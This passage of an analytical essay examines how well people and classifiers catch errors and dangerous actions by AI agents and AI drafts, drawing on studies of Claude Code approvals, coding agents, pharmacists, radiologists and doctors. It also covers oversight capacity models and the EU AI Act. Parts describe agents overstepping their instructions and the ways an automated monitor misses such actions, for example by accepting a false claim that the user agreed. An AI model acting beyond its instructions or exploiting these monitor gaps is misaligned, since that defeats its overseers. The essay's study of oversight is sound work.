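The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would lose nothing if a command wiped the study environment. Being paid by a vendor to finish a coding task also gave them a reason to keep clicking. A developer with months of work on the disk might read more carefully, but developers at work usually have no evaluator watching, which might make them less careful. The real detection rate could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

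Anthropic also sells the product, and it published the result in the announcement that made the automated check the default for most subscribers. Both people and the software would have had different rates with different dangerous commands. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment either, so readers can't tell from the 89% how many harmless commands the check would have blocked.

Its figures from real use show a similar pattern, but they are weaker evidence. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check.

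These are shares of flagged sessions rather than of all sessions. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, the percentages will differ even when the real risk is the same. Users were also not randomly assigned to a mode, and those who keep manual approval on may be doing riskier work.

### Why a rejection rate is not a detection rate

The same announcement reports that users reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Neither figure is a detection rate, because nobody knows how many of those commands or plans were bad, so the difference doesn't show that people check plans more carefully than commands.

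Suppose 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous and a user rejects 30 of the 1,000. The user may have stopped the dangerous command along with 29 harmless ones, or stopped 30 harmless ones and approved the dangerous one. The rejection rate is 3% either way, but the detection rate is 100% in the first case and zero in the second. A perfect checker would reject only 0.1% of the commands, and so would look even more careless if judged by rejection rate.

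The 39% has the opposite problem, since it can include error-free plans that users rejected because they preferred another approach or had only just realised what they wanted. The high figure suggests that people read plans, because it's hard to disagree with something unread, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in the middle of a plan they otherwise liked.

The 3% figure also excludes commands that nobody was asked to approve. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all approval prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

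Hospitals publish similar figures for AI-drafted replies to patients. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, and 80% of the messages never got a reply, so an unused draft doesn't mean that someone found something wrong with it.

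### Running the wrong tests

A reviewer can see a dangerous command in the prompt, but a fault in a finished program may stay hidden until the reviewer does something to expose it, such as testing the program.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had an obvious fault that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a hidden fault that those checks missed. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, and they decided when they were finished.

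They fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The researchers traced what happened in each one.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
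| Fixed the fault | 28 |

Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 34 of the 43 failures they never produced any evidence that could have revealed the fault. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose that, nor would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero.

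The participants seem to have left faults unfixed mainly because they couldn't verify the work. They had the tools, but many didn't know which test to run. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. How often people used AI agents made no difference. Overload is a poor explanation, since there were only six tasks and nobody rushed them.

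Some asked the agent itself to check the code or write the tests. That can work, but an agent that missed refunds in the program may well miss them again in the tests.

Participants also usually didn't realize they had failed. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers whether they are sure is therefore a bad way to decide which work needs a second look.

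Time spent on a task was a better guide to whether people recognised the fault. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they recognised it and 5.8 minutes on the ones where they missed it. Some of that difference must be time spent fixing the fault after finding it, so we can't conclude that five more minutes would have led people to catch the faults they missed.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how they had done, and the share of hidden faults fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants were no more likely to do extra checks, but they chose the checks better and understood the results better. Part of the gain may come from learning that the study contained hidden faults. A third of the tasks had one, probably far more than a developer expects on the job, so even the 39% may be too high for real work.

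One result from Dissanayake and colleagues does look like automation bias. When a hidden fault came directly after an obvious one, participants fixed it 12 of 24 times. When the agent had produced one correct program in between, they fixed it 1 of 11 times. That single success may have restored their trust in the agent, but the second group had only six people, and the researchers treat the finding as suggestive.

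Developers also rely on tests outside the laboratory. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, mostly experienced programmers who used agents every day. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. The developers found the agents' code hard to review, and one of their shortcuts was to treat test results as a guarantee that the code was correct.

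### Measuring automation bias

To show automation bias, researchers need to know how people do on the same items without the machine. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* makes this comparison in an experiment where people classified patterns of dark and light cells. On the patterns where a simulated AI system gave wrong advice, unassisted people made errors 4% of the time. People with the advice made errors 35% of the time, and information about the risk of AI error barely helped while the advice was on the screen, lowering the rate to 32%. Since unassisted people rarely made errors on these patterns, the advice must have caused most of the errors people made with it.

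Experts also miss errors in AI outputs. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
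|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is measured from good advice to bad advice, so it includes the loss of any help that good advice gave, and the harm from bad advice alone would be smaller. Even so, very experienced radiologists got more than half the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

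### Pharmacists with an AI adviser

Lester, Rowell and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2025) studied the same problem in pharmacists who check that a bottle contains the right pills. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, 30 pharmacists compared a photograph of the filled bottle with a reference picture of the correct drug. Each did 100 checks alone and 100 with advice from an image-recognition model. For half the pharmacists, the model only indicated whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other half also saw a chart of how certain the model was.

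The model is normally right 98.5% of the time, but the researchers chose images that lowered this to 79% so that pharmacists would see enough incorrect advice. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

| What was in the bottle and what the AI advised | No AI | Advice only | Advice with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI says reject | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI says accept | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
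| Right drug, AI says accept | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI says reject | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

When the rows are weighted by number of trials, pharmacists caught 81% of wrong drugs alone, 91% with the AI's advice and 95% when they also saw the uncertainty chart. Even a deliberately weakened AI seems to have improved the check. False alarms on the right drug went from 5.4% alone to 4.6% with the advice and 7.6% when the chart was added. The chart seems to have made pharmacists more likely to stop any bottle, right or wrong, and the researchers also think it made them more cautious.

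The second row, where the drug is wrong and the AI approves it, matters most for patients. The difference between 83.3% and 76.7% is too small to support Lester and colleagues' conclusion that the uncertainty display protected pharmacists against this kind of bad advice. Each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so each percentage comes from 30 decisions, and the difference is 25 correct decisions against 23.

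The last row is much more reliable, with 240 decisions in each group. When the AI wrongly objected to the right drug, pharmacists who saw only its advice rejected the drug 19% of the time, compared with 5% when they worked without AI. This looks like automation bias, although it leads to an unnecessary recheck rather than a patient getting the wrong pills. However, the checks without AI used different images, so the bottles the AI misjudged may have been harder for everyone.

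*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used webcams to track the eyes of the 30 pharmacists. About a fifth to a quarter of their glances went to the AI's displays, but they looked at the filled bottle as often as before, and for longer when the advice was wrong. They probably noticed that something was wrong. They could check the advice by comparing two pictures, which may be why bad advice hurt their performance much less than the radiologists'.

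After every check, the screen showed them whether their decision had been right, another advantage that a working pharmacist lacks. Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, found that the same pharmacists lost more trust in the AI after each error than they gained after each success. In a real pharmacy, nobody tells the pharmacist when the AI has approved the wrong drug, so trust may only go up. The study also reports that the uncertainty chart raised trust by the end of the session, but that result is significant only on a one-sided test.

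### Deciding before seeing the advice

The obvious remedy for automation bias is to have the person decide first, as ISMP recommends for nurses. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) tested this with 50 pharmacists in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*. In one block of 100 checks, the AI's advice was on the screen from the start. In another, the pharmacist decided first, and the AI's advice appeared only if it differed from that decision. A third block had no AI.

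The study measured trust rather than accuracy. It reports that trust fell most, by about 18 points out of 100, when the AI wrongly challenged a pharmacist who had accepted the right drug. But two labels in the results seem to have been swapped, in which case the largest loss of trust came after the AI approved a wrong drug. Each pharmacist should have seen 16 right drugs that the AI wrongly rejected, which makes 800 for the block with advice from the start. The results list 76 under that label and 800 under the label for wrong drugs that the AI approved.

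The counts also show what the pharmacists decided before seeing any advice, because the AI intervened only when it disagreed. With the two labels exchanged, the first decisions were as follows.

| What was in the bottle and what the AI concluded | Pharmacist's first decision was correct |
|---|---|
| Right drug, AI correct | 2,742 of 2,841 (96.5%) |
| Right drug, AI wrong | 769 of 798 (96.4%) |
| Wrong drug, AI correct | 950 of 1,045 (90.9%) |
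| Wrong drug, AI wrong | 68 of 90 (75.6%) |

The first two rows are almost identical, which gives some support for swapping the labels. The similarity also suggests that the correct drugs the AI wrongly rejected were no harder for pharmacists to judge than other correct drugs. If so, the extra wrong rejections in the 2025 trial came from the AI's advice rather than from difficult images.

Pharmacists and the AI tended to miss the same wrong drugs. Pharmacists caught 91% of the wrong drugs that the AI also caught, but only 76% of those it missed, and they made these decisions before the AI could influence them. This is probably because 93% of the AI's mistakes confused pills of the same colour and shape, which people can also mix up.

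The 76% catch rate here without advice is no better than the 77% or 83% in the second row of the 2025 results, where pharmacists saw the AI approve a wrong drug. The bad advice may therefore have done no harm, and pharmacists may have missed errors mainly because the pills looked alike. This reading is tentative, because the 90 decisions probably rest on a handful of images and the researchers excluded trials with extreme changes in trust.

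Having pharmacists decide first doesn't help with these lookalike pills, because the AI gives no warning when it makes the same mistake as the pharmacist. It does help with other errors. The AI flagged 95 of the 117 wrong drugs that pharmacists first accepted. If they had heeded all 95 warnings and ignored the AI's mistaken ones, they would have caught 98% of the wrong drugs.

About four in five of the AI's objections in this experiment were mistaken, mostly because of its lowered accuracy, so pharmacists had good reason to ignore them. At the AI's normal accuracy of 98.5%, with the same pharmacists, roughly three quarters of its objections would have been correct, and people might respond to them quite differently.

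Studies that measured accuracy disagree about whether people should see the AI's advice before or after forming their own view. Kim, Rowell and colleagues cite one by Yin and colleagues, in which doctors made better diagnoses when they got the advice after making their own judgement. In another, by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the advice first, because those who had already decided rarely changed their minds. Deciding first helps people resist bad advice but makes them quicker to dismiss good advice.

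### Doctors editing AI drafts

Checking an AI-drafted reply is a clear case of a primed check, because the doctor reads a complete answer before thinking of one. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors check such drafts. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, 4 of which contained errors. The researchers looked at what the doctors would have sent.

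According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal properly with the errors, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. If the first figure applies to each error separately, only 25% to 35% of the errors were properly corrected. The detection rate may be higher, because a doctor may have noticed an error but corrected only part of it.

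The two figures also imply that some doctors edited a faulty draft but left the error in. For a typical error, about 14 doctors failed to correct it. About 8 of them sent the draft unchanged, so about 6 changed something else. A hospital that counts edits as proof of review would record those 6 as having checked the message.

The doctors' responses fit automation bias better than overload, since three quarters considered the drafts safe and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload. But all the doctors had drafts, so the study can't show how many would have made the same mistakes writing their own replies. A doctor who lacks the knowledge to recognise an error would miss it however little they trusted the AI.

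Workload is more likely to matter in a real clinic, where doctors have to fit messages around seeing patients. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in AI drafts can give doctors more editing to do. If correcting a draft properly takes as long as writing a reply, a doctor with 40 messages waiting can save time only by checking less carefully.

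## Competing proposals for checking AI outputs

Suppose a clinic gives one doctor six hours a day to check AI-drafted replies to patients. The doctor has six minutes for each draft if there are 60, but only 36 seconds if there are 600, which is barely enough to read the message and the draft, let alone open the patient's chart. Spending six minutes on each of the 600 would take 60 hours, so the clinic would need ten doctors.

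Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the general constraint that the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs can't exceed the time reviewers have. Patent examiners face this constraint when a promotion cuts the hours they're allowed per application. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less valid on average.

Hiring more reviewers helps only temporarily if the volume keeps growing. Naito calculates that at 30% growth a year, doubling the reviewers offsets 2.6 years of growth. Hiring may work better for the clinic than for a patent office, because the clinic's volume depends on how many patients it has, while anyone can file a patent application.

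The table shows four ways to handle the 600 drafts if six of them contain a serious error. It uses invented rates for the share of errors the doctor catches, 90% when spending six minutes on a draft and 30% when spending 36 seconds.

| What the clinic does | Doctor-hours | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|
| Checks all 600 for 36 seconds each | 6 | 4.2 |
| Checks a random 60 for six minutes each | 6 | 5.5 |
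| Checks the 60 that software ranks as riskiest, which include five of the errors | 6 | 1.5 |
| Checks all 600 for six minutes each | 60 | 0.6 |

Checking a random tenth of the drafts is the worst choice, even though the doctor checks each of those carefully. Ranking the drafts by risk first works well here only because the software ranks them well. If the 60 drafts ranked riskiest included only two of the six errors, the clinic would do no better than by rushing through all of them.

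### Helping the reviewer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) want to improve the reviewer's job. Developers can't test every sequence of actions an agent might take, so somebody has to judge its actions while it works. That person is now usually the user, who gets a stream of prompts and little help in judging them.

Doing the job also weakens the skills it requires. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator has had when it fails.

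Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberate pauses. A reviewer might have to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or say what assumption an approval rests on. Employers would also enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. Under the proposal, reviewers shouldn't benefit from approval or have output targets that reward speed. Missing a planted error could trigger a break or retraining.

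Scheduled breaks and rotation have the advantage of not depending on reviewers to notice that they are tired. In the pharmacy simulation by Reilley and colleagues, the busier students didn't seem to notice the extra load.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry that careless approval could create a feedback loop. If a company trains its models on user approvals, and tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, the next model may produce more output like that. This is plausible, but they present it as a possibility, not a measured effect.

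The main objection is that better support may not lead people to catch more errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested this with a web-browsing agent in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology company used the existing interface. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

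The researchers then designed an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a final study, also with 12 participants, people using this interface found errors faster but weren't meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the extra confidence is worrying.

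Mitchell and colleagues reply that a better interface isn't enough, and that employers also have to change how people work. That may be right, but breaks can't solve most of the problem, because the paid testers who approved Claude Code's commands missed most of the dangerous ones even early in a session.

Preserving skill looks more promising, because advanced programmers fixed far more hidden faults than beginners did in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. But this result doesn't show that a weekly session without AI would maintain people's skills.

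A 30-second pause on each of the clinic's 600 drafts would also take five of the doctor's six hours, so the clinic could use pauses only if the doctor saw far fewer drafts.

### Asking the reviewer less often

The usual assumption is that sending more actions to a person makes a system safer, or at worst wastes the person's time. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer for whom this is false. The reviewer judges every action correctly up to a capacity, C. After that, reliability falls by 0.02 with each further review until it reaches a floor of 0.2:

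reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (number of the review − C), but never below 0.2

With C = 50, the 70th review is 20 past capacity, so its reliability is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Reliability falls to 0.2 by the 90th review and stays there.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions in a day, and ten dangerous ones are spread evenly among them. If all 100 go to this reviewer, the reviewer catches all five dangerous actions in the first 50 but only two or three of the five in the second 50, so about 2.4 get through. Now suppose software sends the reviewer only the 50 it rates riskiest, which include nine of the dangerous ones. The reviewer catches all nine, and only the one the software left out gets through.

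Sending the reviewer only the 50 riskiest actions is safer than sending everything, because each harmless action reviewed makes later reviews a little less reliable. But the software that picks the 50 has to be reasonably good at identifying dangerous actions. If it picked only seven of the ten dangerous actions, the other three would get through, which is worse than sending everything.

Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions that an AI model and some fixed rules had scored for risk.

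| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent at the safest setting | Danger that gets through at that setting | Danger that gets through if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or a block. When a reviewer with a capacity of 50 sees every action, about 32 of those 83 get through, compared with about 18 at the safest setting.

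Even the safest setting sends this reviewer about 90 actions, well past the capacity of 50, because the risk scores are too poor to allow fewer. To avoid approving any dangerous action without review, the software would have to send the reviewer nearly every safe one too. In this model, how much a company should send depends on the quality of its software as well as its reviewers' capacity.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve and didn't measure it in people, which is the model's big weakness. Because the modeled reviewers tire so quickly, it isn't surprising that sending them everything turns out worse. Turan says this plainly and calls for a study of real reviewers.

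Real curves may look quite different. The neuroradiology figures, for example, showed no safe stretch followed by a steep fall. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers also make mistakes when they are fresh.

On the other hand, the model leaves out two things that favour asking reviewers less often. Two thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, because most were hard cases. In normal use nearly all actions are harmless, so software could approve many more automatically at little risk. The model also omits the prevalence effect, which should weaken when a reviewer sees only doubtful actions.

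Somebody still has to decide what counts as risky. Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious one called 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Real people might differ by more or by less, but a company can't assume that the software's default setting is neutral and leave the choice to it.

An agent can also ask for approval less often by finishing a whole piece of work and then showing all the changes together, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. This gives the reviewer some context for each change. But it doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as sending confidential data to an outside website.

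### Letting software approve routine actions

Auto mode, the automated check described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, goes further and asks the user only when the agent keeps getting blocked or can't find a safer way to proceed. The agent can read files and edit project files without any check, because the user can review the edits later. An AI classifier judges almost everything else, including most commands.

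The classifier receives the user's request and the agent's proposed command, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier commands. If the agent wrote that the user had already agreed to a deletion, a classifier given that text might treat it as true. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on a test set of real cases.

Hiding the agent's work from the classifier is a lot like handing a colleague the chart and the syringe without saying what the syringe contains. But the classifier judges the agent's command without working out what command it would have run itself, so this isn't a full independent double check. The classifier also can't check details that depend on the hidden work. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a particular job, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up the job's name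 or made it up.

The best argument for the automated check is that it can err toward blocking, because the agent can usually try something else when a command is wrongly blocked. The classifier first makes a quick decision, with instructions to block if in doubt, and then reconsiders anything it would block. The first step alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, and the two steps together blocked 0.4%.

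That second look also lets more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% after the first step to 17% after both. With so few cases, the true rate after both steps could be from about 9% to 30%. It could be higher for dangerous actions in general, because the test included only actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged later, and none that went unnoticed.

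In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, if a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the change's history.

The classifier has changed since then. Anthropic says that work with the testing company Apollo Research cut the miss rate on a set of artificial attacks from 12% to 7%, but warns that this isn't the rate on real work.

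Naito objects to any use of AI to verify AI. The checker can be wrong, so it needs checking too, and a person who approves an output because the checker passed it is vouching for work that nobody has reviewed. The two systems may also make the same mistakes.

This is a good reason not to rely on the classifier without testing it, but a company can measure how often it catches errors by running thousands of planted ones through it overnight, which isn't possible with a person. But these tests don't determine who is responsible when the classifier is wrong.

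Anthropic still advises users to review an agent's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves rather than rely on the check. This is sensible, since someone who examines one important change a day is in a much better position to judge it than someone clicking through dozens of prompts. But Bainbridge's irony applies here too, because a person who leaves all the routine work to software gets little practice for reviewing the important changes.

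### Requiring a second person

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively. It doesn't specify how many people for most of these systems, but paragraph 5 requires at least two for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people by features such as their face or voice without their active involvement.

The European Commission's *Article 14* bars anyone from acting on a remote biometric identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Commission's *Biometrics* gives the example of stadium cameras whose images are compared with a database after an incident. A face scanner at the stadium entrance doesn't count as remote, because people actively step in front of it.

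The law adds a second person to one narrow task where a mistake, such as accusing the wrong person of a crime, can be very serious. ISMP recommends a similar approach for hospitals.

However, the requirement has broad exceptions in some of the areas where a wrong match can do the most harm. It doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

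The rule also isn't in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the start date at 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that this date is fixed whether or not technical standards are ready. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

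Two people may also add less than the law seems to expect. It requires them to verify the match "separately" but doesn't bar the second person from knowing what the first decided. The explanatory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* allows one of the two to be the system's operator and says automatic logs of the separate verifications could be sufficient. Like two signatures on a drug chart, a log can show that two people confirmed the match, but it doesn't by itself show that the second person checked independently.

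Both people may also start from the match the system proposed, which would predispose both to accept it. Suppose each person alone would accept a wrong match 20% of the time. Both would accept it 4% of the time if their errors were independent, but 12% of the time if their errors were highly dependent, by Swain and Guttmann's formula.

A stricter version would give each person the camera image and several possible faces, without revealing which one the system had chosen. Each would record an answer before seeing the other's. Article 14 allows this, but an organisation could probably also comply by having two people approve the system's match without checking it independently.

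For other high-risk systems, Article 14 relies partly on reviewers being aware of automation bias. Information about this bias barely helped in the experiment with light and dark cells, so awareness alone may have little effect.

### Rejecting approval as the main safeguard

Some critics think these proposals don't go far enough. Ben Green argued in 2022 that people mostly can't do the oversight that policies ask of them, so requiring a human to approve decisions can make a faulty government algorithm look acceptable. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that its planned oversight works. Mitchell and colleagues cite Green to support their point that having an overseer doesn't guarantee reliable oversight, but they still want to help the overseer.

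Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that a police force can't have both the full time savings of AI-written analysis and meaningful oversight of it. In their view, when a narrow tool gives an officer a risk score, the officer can add context that the tool lacks. But when a general-purpose model writes the whole analysis, the officer can find an error in it only by already knowing the right analysis or working it out, and then no longer needs the AI's version.

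This is the most serious objection to human approval, because it would hold even if reviewers were rested, skilled and attentive. But it applies to some errors much more than others. Suppose an AI system summarises 40 witness statements. If it invents a sighting and attributes it to a witness, an officer can find the error in a minute by looking up that statement, but the officer may have to read all 40 to notice that the summary leaves out the one statement that contradicts the rest.

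Some work is also much easier to check than to do. A pharmacist can compare two photographs of a pill in seconds, and running a program's tests is quicker than writing the program. Relins and Birks reply that even easy checks can mislead, citing research by Rein in which AI-written programs passed their tests but were often unfit for use.

They also doubt that organisations can reserve careful review for high-stakes outputs. A summary of an incident report may seem routine until a supervisor uses it to decide whether somebody is at risk. Anthropic's advice has the same problem, though a command that changes a live database is probably easier to recognise as high-stakes than a summary that will matter later.

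Relins and Birks propose that police forces prefer narrow tools where these exist, and pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed ways to evaluate it for specific police tasks. They also propose giving an independent body authority over its use.

One objection to a pause is that people make mistakes too and would be left with the backlog. Naito answers that the number of serious failures is what matters. If a clinic's doctors wrote 60 replies a day and got 2% wrong, they would send about one bad reply a day. An AI system that wrote 600 a day and got 1% wrong would send six. This is a fair point, but it leaves out the 540 patients who might otherwise have had no reply.

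A middle course is to use the reviewers to measure the system instead of approving its outputs. In the simplest version, the clinic's doctor would write fresh replies to a random 60 of the 600 messages each day and compare them with the drafts. This would catch few of that day's errors. But after 20 days the doctor would have examined 1,200 drafts, and if 12 were wrong, the system's error rate would probably be between 0.5% and 1.7%. Green wants an agency to have this kind of evidence, and the clinic could collect it before sending any drafts to patients.

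### What carries over from pharmacy

The most useful lesson from pharmacy is probably to check the thing itself rather than a description of it. An agent's summary of its work has the same weakness as the syringe labels in Nashville, so a reviewer should look at the command, the changed file or the original witness statement.

The practice of hiding the first answer also applies to reviewing AI outputs, as does giving reviewers specific items to check, such as whether the dose in a reply matches the chart.

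Hospitals also prefer to make an error impossible when they can. The equivalent for an AI agent is a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't reach anything important. Anthropic considers this safe but a lot of work to maintain, because every new capability needs setting up and many tasks need access to the outside world.

Pharmacy's numbers don't carry over to AI outputs, especially the 95% detection rate, which was doubtful even for hospitals. A daily limit on the number of items would also be hard to apply, because AI outputs vary more than cervical smears do. One may be a single line and the next a long program. Naito has the same problem with patents, where one application may have three claims and another 50.

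Many AI outputs also have no single correct answer, unlike an insulin dose, which two nurses working separately should calculate identically. Two officers who summarise the same statements will write different summaries, and both may be good. This makes a full independent double check difficult for open-ended work, though people can still compare the facts in the two versions.

AI outputs are in some ways easier to check than medications. A user can often undo an agent's edits, so a later review is sometimes good enough, whereas a nurse can't take back an injection. An AI system that misreads one kind of message may also repeat the error in dozens of the 600 drafts, in which case even a small sample is likely to reveal the pattern.

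### A trial to compare the proposals

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. The clinic could pass a checklist even if its doctor spent 36 seconds on each draft, so testing the proposals requires an experiment.

Researchers could randomly assign doctors to six groups, all handling the same kinds of patient message:

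| Group | Who checks the replies |
|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | One doctor sees every AI draft |
| Supported approval | The same, with breaks, rotation and a first opinion before seeing the draft |
| Selective approval | One doctor sees only the drafts that software ranks as risky |
| Automated check | Software approves routine drafts, and a doctor reviews the high-stakes ones |
| Two people | Two doctors judge each draft without seeing each other's answers |
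| No AI | Doctors write the replies themselves |

Each group should have the same total number of doctor-hours, or the two-person group would have an unfair advantage. Researchers would run the trial at both 60 and 600 messages per six-hour day of doctor time, because a method that works at six minutes per draft may fail at 36 seconds. The doctors who write their own replies couldn't answer 600 messages in that time, so the researchers would also have to count unanswered messages.

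The drafts would contain planted errors, both omissions and false statements, and someone would have to remove any that the checkers missed before a patient saw them. The group without AI would have no drafts to plant errors in, so independent doctors would have to judge its replies. They should judge a sample from every other group in the same way. The researchers would also record false alarms and delays.

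Telling a 70% detection rate from an 80% one takes about 290 planted errors per group. If one in every 100 drafts contains a planted error, each group needs 29,000 drafts, which would take one doctor 48 working days at 600 drafts a day, or 483 days at 60 a day. As with the pharmacy workload study, the real numbers would be higher. The trial would also have to last for months to test whether regular practice without AI preserves a doctor's skill.
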